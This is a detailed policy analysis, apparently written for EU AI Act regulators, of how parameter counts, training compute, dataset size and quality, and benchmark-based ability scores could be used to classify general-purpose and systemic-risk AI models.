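| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
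| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

By the short formula, another 3% of compute would take V4-Pro past the 10^25 threshold. That margin is too small to settle the model's classification, because the formula covers only pre-training and leaves out the part of attention that grows with text length. DeepSeek extended the training texts to a million tokens, although it also redesigned attention to reduce the compute that long texts need. After pre-training, it used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and then distilled them into one model. The Commission's exclusion for teacher models probably covers the specialists, but the final distillation stage does count. A provider with a model this close to the threshold should add up the compute from every phase before deciding that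 it needn't notify the Commission.

Some models don't have a single active parameter count. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of novelty in language model outputs, lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 8 billion active parameters on input. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives 16 billion active at inference time, when the model is in use. An outsider's compute estimate would differ by a factor of two depending on the figure chosen. The provider can avoid the problem by directly counting the operations in a training pass, a method the Commission accepts for any architecture.

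Multiplying parameters by training examples would give too low a compute figure for models that reuse parameters. As Erben and colleagues explain, many image-recognition models apply the same parameters to one part of a picture after another, so their compute also depends on the size of the picture. For the image generator among its eight examples, the Commission estimated compute from chip-hours instead.

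### Size and capability

Within a family of models that share a design and training method, larger models are usually more capable. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, rates models by the task difficulty at which they fail half the time, averaged over several kinds of ability. The ratings of Meta's Llama 3 models rose from 1.61 at one billion parameters to 3.63 at 90 billion, but only to 3.73 at 405 billion.

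Comparisons between model families are much less reliable. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its far larger reasoning model R1 scored 3.68, almost the same as the Llama model 58 times its size. Another distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did better than Llama's 11-billion-parameter version. A low parameter count therefore gives weak support to a provider contesting the presumption of high-impact capabilities, since a small model distilled from a strong one could still be close to the frontier.

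Burden and colleagues plotted these scores against both parameter count and training compute, but the values on their compute axis appear to be wrong. The highest value marked is 10^22 FLOP, while their formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama model. Their results can therefore support a conclusion about parameter count, but not about whether compute predicts the scores better.

Models of a given size also improve from one generation to the next. DeepSeek compared V4-Flash with its earlier V3.2 before post-training, under the same test conditions. V4-Flash has less than half the total parameters and about a third of the active ones, yet it scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. V3.2 scored higher on some coding and mathematics tests, including by seven points on one coding benchmark. DeepSeek credits the overall improvement to better architecture, data and training methods. DeepSeek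 chose and ran the tests itself, so the exact margin should be treated with some caution, but the result agrees with Hooker's example of Llama-3 8B and Falcon 180B.

Counting active instead of total parameters can reverse a ranking by size. DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but only about an eleventh as many active ones, and DeepSeek used roughly a twelfth of the compute to pre-train it. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed the other open models of its time. Of these three measures, only total parameter count would have ranked the two models in order of performance.

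That could be a coincidence, since the two companies used different data and methods. *K2-Horizon* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison between a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion, of which about 4 billion are active. Both were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The dense model has seven times as many active parameters and so needed roughly seven times the compute, but the mixture-of-experts model matched it or came within a few points on every benchmark reported. This suggests that parameters that are inactive for one token still contribute to what a model can do over many tokens.

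The clearest benefit of a larger total parameter count seems to be factual knowledge. V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4-Flash. Before post-training, it scored 55% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, while V4-Flash scored 30%. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, they scored 90% and 89%. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size. It also found that the finished V4-Flash could reach comparable results on reasoning tasks when given more computation to work out its answers, though it still trailed on more complex tasks that require a model to act over many steps. These differences can't be due to total size alone, because V4-Pro also had nearly four times the training compute.

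The best case for keeping parameters as a separate criterion in Annex XIII is that compute estimates for mixture-of-experts models leave out the inactive parameters, which seem to matter. But their effect is modest compared with the differences between developers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, was then the largest open model by parameter count, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same total and scores 341 on Artificial Analysis's overall index. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 324 with a fifth of the parameters. A parameter count is therefore most informative in a designation decision when the Commission compares it with the counts of similar models from the same developer and period.

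### Verifying the count of an open-weight model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, which are the learned values of its parameters, anyone can count the parameters. The files store the weights in tables, and the parameter count is the total number of entries in those tables.

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the parameters of DeepSeek-V3 layer by layer. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers has 129,280 rows, one for each possible token, and 7,168 columns, or about 0.93 billion parameters. A separate table of the same size turns the model's final calculations back into tokens. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million parameters. A layer with experts contains 257 of them and, with its attention and router, has 11.5 billion parameters. The model has 58 of these layers and three smaller dense ones. Together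 with the two token tables, they total 671 billion parameters, the figure DeepSeek stated.

The active count can be checked from the same tables. For each token, DeepSeek-V3 uses nine experts per layer, eight selected by the router and one shared. Excluding the other 248 experts and the input table, where the model only looks up a row, gives 36.6 billion parameters, which DeepSeek rounds to 37 billion.

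File size offers a quicker but rougher check on parameter count. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so a model stored in that format has about half as many parameters as its files have bytes. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the 16-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at 51.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 1.07 billion bytes), which implies 27.8 billion parameters. It lists the 8-bit version at 28.8 gibibytes. At one byte per parameter, that would imply 30.9 billion, probably because some parameters are still stored in a longer format. Compressing a model shrinks its files without changing the number of parameters, so anyone using file size as a check must know the number format.

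Even for an open-weight model, an outsider can verify only the parameter count and has to rely on the developer for the other input to the compute formula, the number of training tokens. But the parameter count is enough to calculate how much data the model would need to cross a threshold. Artificial Analysis lists Kimi K3.1 Pro with 104 billion active parameters, so the model would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens. With the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, it would reach 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is therefore likely to be above the threshold if Moonshot AI trained it on a typical amount of data for 2026.

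### Inferring the size of a closed model

Outsiders can't check the parameter counts of the leading closed models. *AlienBench*, which covers Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, among others, reports that the providers of the proprietary models don't disclose them.

A model's price and speed give some indication of its active parameter count, because a model with more active parameters needs more computation for each token it generates. But price and speed also depend on the provider's profit margin, chips and number formats. A low price or a high speed can make a very large active count implausible, while a high price may just reflect what customers will pay. The total count is hard to infer from either, because inactive experts increase the memory a model needs but add little computation per token.

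Parameter count can also be estimated from the compute formula, by dividing an estimate of training compute by six times an assumed number of tokens. The errors multiply, so if the compute estimate and the token count could each be wrong by a factor of three, the parameter count could be wrong by a factor of nine. The reasoning can also be circular, as it would be for Claude Opus 4, because Epoch AI's compute figure for that model depends on an assumed parameter count.

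Benchmark scores are no better a guide to a model's size. In the study by Burden and colleagues, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's score could be mistaken for that of a model with 405 billion parameters.

The AI Office can request a model's technical documentation instead of relying on such guesses, and Annex XI of the Act requires that documentation to include the number of parameters. For a closed model, the Office should ask for the total count, the active count and the dimensions of each layer. Its staff can then calculate the count from the dimensions, as outsiders do for open models, and check that the provider's figures are consistent. They would need access to the weights to confirm that the provider's description is true.

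## Dataset size as a criterion

Annex XIII(b) refers to "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens". Size is easier to quantify than quality, but two people can count the tokens in the same dataset and get very different totals. Anyone who relies on a token count needs to know what it includes.

### What a token count includes

Developers often train on the same text more than once. If a provider passes a dataset of 4 trillion unique tokens through the model three times, the model sees 12 trillion tokens. The compute formula uses the 12 trillion figure. Annex XIII refers to the dataset itself, which fits the 4 trillion figure better. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the form in which every provider must describe its data publicly, also fits the 4 trillion figure better, because it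 requires the size of the data after filtering and before training.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training for up to four passes over a dataset gave nearly the same results as training on the same amount of new text, and that further repetition helped less and less. The number of tokens seen in training is therefore a fair guide to how much text a model could learn from up to about four passes, but overstates it after that.

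The count also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokeniser averages four characters per token and another five, a collection of 44 trillion characters comes to 11 trillion tokens with the first and 8.8 trillion with the second. Naming the tokeniser removes this ambiguity, but the Commission makes it optional. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, named the tokeniser for SmolLM3, its language model with 3 billion parameters. It reported 11 trillion tokens, counted with the tokeniser from one of Meta's Llama models.

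A byte count doesn't depend on a tokeniser, and a draft template that the AI Office presented in January 2025 let providers give dataset size in either tokens or bytes. But similar text can take up more bytes in one language than in another. In the most common text encoding, a Greek letter takes up two bytes and an unaccented English letter only one.

Images, audio and video have no natural equivalent in text tokens. The Commission counts images individually and measures audio and video in hours. Even hours can be misleading, because a provider may train on a transcript instead of the recording. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that transcripts represent part of the audio. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech would give about 12 billion tokens of transcript, which would add only about 0.1% to a text dataset of 10 trillion tokens.

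Token counts are also hard to interpret when the text is synthetic. A model can rewrite an article ten times, which multiplies the tokens tenfold but adds few new facts. It can also write worked solutions that pass on much of its ability to a weaker model. The token count could be the same in both cases, so it matters more which model wrote the text and how much of the dataset it wrote. The European Commission requires providers to name general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate data, but not to say how much each one contributed. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 for GPT-6 Astra, together with specialised models that it doesn't name.

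Data used after pre-training usually adds little to the total. Hugging Face pre-trained SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens and then trained it on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text. The second stage used only about 1% as much data, although its purpose was to teach the model to work through problems. The Commission's public summary covers all stages of training, but providers may leave "dynamic datasets" (presumably data that keeps changing) out of the size estimate.

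### Trading tokens for parameters

Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute a developer can increase one only by reducing the other. At the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a model with one billion parameters sees about 17 trillion tokens. A developer that instead uses 20 tokens per parameter gets a very different model:

10^23 = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

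N ≈ 29 billion parameters, and D ≈ 0.58 trillion tokens

The smaller model has 29 times as much data, yet the two are level on compute.

The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022). Developers at the time were building very large models and training them on comparatively little data. To find the best mix of model size and data for a given amount of compute, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used roughly the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

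They also fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is error that no model can remove. The second falls as parameters increase and the third falls as data increases. The formula gives a loss of 2.13 for the one-billion-parameter model and 2.01 for the 29-billion-parameter model. With unlimited data, the smaller model's loss would still be 2.04, because its size limits what it can learn. These figures are rough, since 17 trillion tokens is far more than any of the original experiments used. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found errors in the constants, but the larger model still has the lower loss under their corrected values.

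Developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because that ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the larger model needs 29 times as much compute per token. Once it has processed 1.7 trillion tokens for users, it has used as much compute in operation as in training. Google applied this reasoning to its first Gemini models, as described in a paper that HackerNoon reposted. Google used Hoffmann's method to choose the amount of data for the largest models, and trained the smaller ones on significantly more tokens to get better performance for a given amount of compute in operation.

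Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports that the company's model, trained on 11 trillion tokens (about 3,700 per parameter), outperforms Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so more data didn't produce the better model even at the same size.

Across models of different sizes, the token count is a still poorer guide:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
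|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's smallest example | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, was trained on the most tokens. Llama 3.1 405B took about 300 times as much compute with less than half as many tokens. Compute doesn't rank the models perfectly by capability either, since the two DeepSeek models used less of it than Llama 3.1 but are much newer and very probably more capable. Still, a regulator that looked only at tokens would rank the smallest model first.

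Dataset size is also a weak test of whether a model is general-purpose, because a large dataset can be narrow. A developer could train on trillions of tokens of weather readings and still have a model that only forecasts the weather.

### Experiments on data quality

Many developers filter web text with a classifier, a small model trained on examples of text they consider good. They use it to score every page in a large web collection and keep the pages with the highest scores. To test the filter, they train identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and compare the benchmark results.

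In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) filtered FineWeb-2, a multilingual web dataset, and trained models with one billion parameters on up to 119 billion tokens. Models trained on the best filtered data matched the MMLU exam score of those trained on unfiltered data with as little as 15% of the training tokens. By that measure, one filtered token was equivalent to almost seven unfiltered ones. Small models' results on one exam can't establish the ratio for frontier models, but the difference is large enough to make raw token counts hard to compare. Hugging Face used the filtered dataset, FineWeb2-HQ, to train SmolLM3.

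In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained larger models, each with 8 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens each, so that size, data volume and compute were equal. The model trained on their best data scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the one trained on DCLM, an earlier filtered dataset.

The Nemotron-CC paper also found that strict filtering can leave too little text for a long training run. DCLM and a similar dataset had discarded about 90% of the available text, so a run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat the remaining text heavily. The Nvidia team therefore filtered less strictly and had a model rewrite some of the text. The full dataset had 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion were synthetic. It matched DCLM on MMLU and contained four times as many unique tokens of real text. The best dataset for a short run may be a poor one for a long run,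 so a regulator can't judge a dataset's quality without knowing how many tokens the provider plans to train on.

The choice of benchmark matters too. The team trained another 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including 7.2 trillion from the new dataset. It scored 5 points higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, but only half a point higher on average across ten tasks. Selecting data with a classifier trained to prefer educational text would probably help most on exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU.

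These results make a numerical quality threshold unrealistic. The AI Office could, in principle, train a standard small model on a sample of each provider's data and compare the scores. But it would need access to the data, and the biases of the benchmarks it chose would become part of the legal test. Filters can also favour text that resembles the test questions. Once the provider has trained its model, testing that model is simpler and gives more direct evidence.

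Before training is complete, the provider's own filtering experiments are more useful. If a provider has found that its new dataset gives the same results with a third of the tokens, the Commission should know this before it compares the model with older ones by data size or compute.

### Reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the dataset can be a list of problems with a way of checking the answers, because the model writes its own attempts. Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems of 100 tokens each, and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt. The problems contain 1 million tokens, and the attempts contain 1.6 billion. Either number could be called the size of the dataset, and both are far smaller than a pre-training dataset of 10 trillion tokens.

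In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems produced the same score.

Much of that gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format. The researchers attributed 8.6 points to improvement beyond formatting. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a larger model from the same family gained 21 points on MATH500 when it was rewarded at random, compared with 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards didn't produce similar gains in Llama or OLMo models. The likely explanation is that the Qwen models had already acquired the ability in pre-training and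 the extra training drew it out.

A small set of problems can therefore greatly change what a model does in use, though the effect varies by model. An official shouldn't assume that a new version is about as capable as the old one just because the provider added only a few thousand problems. The number of attempts, the compute used for them and the test scores before and after training would all be more informative than the number of problems.

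### What providers disclose

In the public summary, providers choose one of three size bands for each kind of data:

| Data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

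The European Commission kept the size bands broad to protect trade secrets, and it doesn't require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources. Providers must describe their filtering measures, but not how they selected data to increase a model's capability. An outsider therefore learns the dataset's rough size but almost nothing about its quality.

The middle text band covers a ten-thousandfold range, and the top band has no upper limit. OpenAI ticked the top band for both GPT-5.2, which it placed on the EU market in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which followed nine months later. SmolLM3 is also in that band. *EU AI Act: AI training-data transparency*, an online comparison of summaries, places Microsoft's Phi-4 models in the middle band. Microsoft reported 14 billion parameters and 9.8 trillion training tokens for the original Phi-4, which gives about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, four times SmolLM3's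 compute, even though SmolLM3 is in the higher band.

The bands are more useful for a model whose active parameter count, N, is known. If the model was trained on more than 10 trillion text tokens, its training compute was greater than 6 × N × 10^13 FLOP. Any such model with at least 1.7 billion active parameters is above 10^23 FLOP. The band can confirm that a model is above 10^25 FLOP only if the model has at least 167 billion active parameters.

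One summary may also cover several models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers can't tell from a single size band how much data Google used for each model.

Many providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four summaries, plus an unlabelled Microsoft document with a similar structure, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The count had risen to 39 when enforcement began in August, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of the three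 researchers work. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and the lab judged that another 46 models needed one. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

AI Accountability Lab grades the transparency of each summary, not the training data itself. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ and SmolLM3 a B+, but this is not evidence that SmolLM3 had better training data.

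The AI Office can obtain much more than the public summary. Under Annex XI, the technical documentation must include the number of data points, where the data came from, and how the provider cleaned and filtered it. The European Commission also expects providers to tell companies that build on a model about the type, origin and curation of its data. "Data points" could mean documents, images or tokens, so the AI Office should ask for the number of unique tokens, the number of tokens seen in training and the tokeniser used. It should also ask what share of the text is synthetic. For open-source models that are exempt from the documentation duties, the AI Office may have only the public summary until it makes a formal request.

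### Microsoft's case for compute over data

While the Commission was preparing its guidelines, Microsoft argued in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025) that data is "far less reliable" than compute as a proxy for capability. The document's text doesn't name Microsoft, but the German parliament's lobbying register shows that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH submitted it to the German economics ministry on 23 June 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

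Microsoft gave three reasons: data quality matters more than volume, methods for measuring data are less developed than those for compute, and providers have to track compute anyway. It considered direct tests of capability better than either proxy. The company also had an interest in the outcome, since in the same paper it asked for the systemic-risk threshold to be raised to 10^26 FLOP and for providers to be allowed to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data.

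The filtering experiments support the first reason, but that reason also counts against compute. In the Nvidia comparison, the two models were trained with the same compute and the same number of tokens, so neither figure could have predicted the 5.6-point difference. Compute is a better criterion than dataset size mainly because it also depends on the number of parameters. It therefore ranks Llama 3.1 405B above a 600-million-parameter model, while token count ranks it below.

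Microsoft's point about measurement is stronger. A provider can estimate compute from its chips without counting any tokens. If it uses the parameter-based method, it needs only the number of tokens its model processed, so it doesn't have to choose between counting unique and repeated tokens. Erben and colleagues add that a cloud company could verify compute use without seeing the provider's confidential information. An outsider would find it much harder to verify a dataset's size or quality that way. Erben and colleagues also conclude that the alternatives to compute score worse as measures of a model's potential before release.

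The third reason is sound for large providers, which must calculate compute to know whether they have to notify the Commission. Microsoft weakened it somewhat by arguing elsewhere in the paper that there was no standard method for measuring compute and that isolating the compute used to generate synthetic data was technically infeasible.

The argument succeeds against using dataset size as a threshold, but it is a weaker reason to ignore data when judging an individual model, because a description of the data can supply facts that compute leaves out. For example, a small model trained largely on the outputs of a frontier model could have an ordinary compute figure and token count. The name of the frontier model and the share of the training text it generated would be the first signs that the small model deserved a closer look.

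## Benchmarks that test whether a model is general-purpose

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Parameters, tokens and compute are only indirect evidence of that ability, so testing the model is the more natural approach. Burden and colleagues propose a procedure for this in their study for the Joint Research Centre. An evaluator determines how demanding a task the model can handle in each of four areas of ability, then combines the results into one measure of generality. They leave the regulator to set the pass mark.

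### The four domains

Psychologists have long divided human intelligence into separate abilities, and earlier researchers adapted these into a list of 14 for AI. Burden and colleagues chose four of them, which they call domains:

- attention and search: finding the relevant information in a stream of data;
- comprehension and compositional expression: understanding language or other meaningful content, and producing it;
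- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples and learning from instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning: working with numbers and drawing conclusions from premises.

The paper limits its list to four domains to reduce the work of testing. It leaves out physical interaction with the world, for instance, because a model can do many demanding tasks without it. The paper accepts that a different selection would be defensible. None of the four domains covers knowledge of subjects such as law or biology, which favours models that reason well but know less.

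Before testing, the evaluator excludes any model that can't take instructions for varied tasks. This step alone would probably rule out the Commission's chess, weather and speech-transcription examples. The evaluator also decides which tools the model may use, because a calculator or web search can greatly extend what it can do. A model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and audio, has to show competence in only one.

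### From test questions to ability scores

The study uses a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Averaging a model's accuracy over several benchmarks would be simpler, but benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. All four of the study's researchers also helped to develop ADeLe, so their recommendation of it is not independent.

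Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question on 18 scales, from 0 (the question doesn't require the ability) to 5 or more. A puzzle about what follows from statements such as "all A are B" and "some B are C" might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five human raters, where 1 would be perfect.

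Six of the 18 scales cover the four domains, because comprehension and expression have separate scales, as do logical and quantitative reasoning. To score a model on logical reasoning, for example, the evaluator takes four steps:

1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for logic. A question at level 3 for logic and level 5 for chemistry is left out, because the model might fail it for lack of chemistry.
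2. Calculate the share of questions the model answers correctly at each level of logic.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares.
4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's ability score.

On the scale for knowledge of natural sciences, 3,785 questions remained after the first step. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability score was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average accuracy to below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3 because its accuracy at each level wouldn't change.

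A model with an ability score of 4 still fails half the questions at level 4, so the score is a generous measure of competence at that level. Some scores also depend on few questions. Only 290 questions count towards verbal expression, and just one of them is at level 5, according to the supplement to Zhou and colleagues' 2026 version of the paper, published in *Nature* under the same title. A regulator would need more questions before classifying models based on a difference of a tenth of a level.

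### Combining the scores

Burden and colleagues compare the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. If a model scores 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth, its arithmetic mean is 4.0. Its geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the scores, is 3.3. Its harmonic mean, four divided by the sum of 1/score, is 2.5. Strong domains make up for a weak one most under the arithmetic mean and least under the harmonic mean.

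They calculated all three for 15 language models. The table leaves out two early OpenAI models that scored below 1:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
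| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means gave the same classifications at every pass mark the study tried, from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. The study suggests using the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest. That is reasonable for these models, whose abilities are fairly even. But the geometric or harmonic mean would be safer for a model whose generality is in doubt because of one glaring weakness, such as a mathematics specialist that handles ordinary language badly.

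The choice of threshold matters far more. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5.

A regulator could also count how many domains reach the bar instead of averaging the scores. Burden and colleagues suggest three out of four as one possible rule, because requiring all four would exclude an otherwise general model that is weak in one domain. The imaginary model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would pass this rule at a bar of 4.0. Their experiment counted the six scales instead of the four domains, so it doesn't directly test this rule. It shows that changing the required number can reclassify several models at once, since many have similar scores.

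### What a bar of 4.0 would do

The study describes 4.0 as an intermediate threshold that captures the models people intuitively consider general-purpose, and gives GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in the study's table and falls below 4.0 on all three averages. The table is more reliable than the description because it contains the calculated scores. Rounding to whole numbers would admit GPT-4o, but also every model down to Llama 3.2 90B. Lowering the threshold to 3.75 would admit GPT-4o and exclude Llama 3.1 405B by 0.02, a difference too small to be meaningful.

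Applied strictly, the bar of 4.0 counts the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 as general-purpose, but not Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained the Llama model with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models, the family DeepSeek started from, on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a 14-billion-parameter model, that comes to at most 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or one twenty-fifth of the Llama model's compute. Because only a general-purpose model can be in the systemic-risk class, neither class's duties would apply to Llama 3.1 405B, even though Meta trained it with almost four times the compute needed for the presumption.

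This is mainly because the bar is too high. Burden and colleagues assumed a bar between 3 and 4 for their experiment to limit how many models would count as general-purpose. But the Act uses its upper class, models with systemic risk, to select a small group of strong models, whereas the definition in Article 3(63) only requires competence over a wide range of tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered early versions of ChatGPT, would fail even at 3.0.

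The Commission's compute criterion implies a much lower threshold score. A model with 3 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 5.6 trillion tokens, half the number Hugging Face used to train SmolLM3. To roughly match the criterion, the threshold would therefore have to include models like Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 2.35. A threshold of about 2 would include such models and also GPT-3.5 Turbo.

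The study's choice of domains probably also contributes to the odd ranking, because it uses none of the five ADeLe scales, out of 18, that measure knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while training it to reason step by step improves logic, learning and abstraction. Including the knowledge scales would probably narrow the small model's lead over Llama 3.1 405B, and might reverse it.

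The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of abilities isn't very important if researchers then build a statistical model to find which ones predict performance. That works for prediction, but a classification rule based on a fixed average is more sensitive to the choice because it sets each ability's weight in advance.

The result is weak evidence against compute as a test of generality, because both models were trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP and both count as general-purpose under the Commission's criterion. Compute ranks them in the opposite order to the test, but ranking matters for identifying models with systemic risk, not for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The study also plots ability against compute, but the compute axis is faulty, so the plot can't establish how closely the two are related. The 2026 supplement by Zhou and colleagues plots ability only against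 parameter count.

### Comparing models with people

The levels are defined by written descriptions, so a score of 4.0 doesn't yet correspond to a particular level of human performance. Burden and colleagues want to calibrate the scales so that about one person in 10 can solve a level-1 task, one in 100 a level-2 task, and so on. A threshold of 4.0 would then require a model to solve half of the tasks that only about one person in 10,000 can solve, which is hard to reconcile with the word "competently" in the Act's definition.

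For the easier levels, a few dozen answers per question would be enough. With 200 questions in each domain and 50 answers per question, the study would need 40,000 answers, which researchers could collect through an online platform. At level 5, they would need to put each question to about 100,000 people to expect one correct answer. The study suggests estimating such levels from easier questions or recruiting experts. If the threshold were near 2, the regulator would not need precise figures for the hardest levels.

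It would still have to choose whose competence to use as the reference, because the Act doesn't specify this. Graduates would set a higher standard than the general public on a science question.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to calibrate the scales using existing results from school tests and reasoning tests. They asked language models to estimate from these results how the whole world population would do. To check the method, they had the models predict a full group's results from a subgroup's. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning tests, but 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren.

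ADeLe's developers assumed that each extra level cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of 10. Romero and colleagues estimated a factor of about 17 for attention and about 1 for comprehension, so a higher comprehension level made almost no difference to how many people succeeded. The exact factors are uncertain because the tests contained few very hard questions. But if the difference is roughly right, level 4 in attention is a very different achievement from level 4 in comprehension, and averaging the two makes little sense without rescaling them first.

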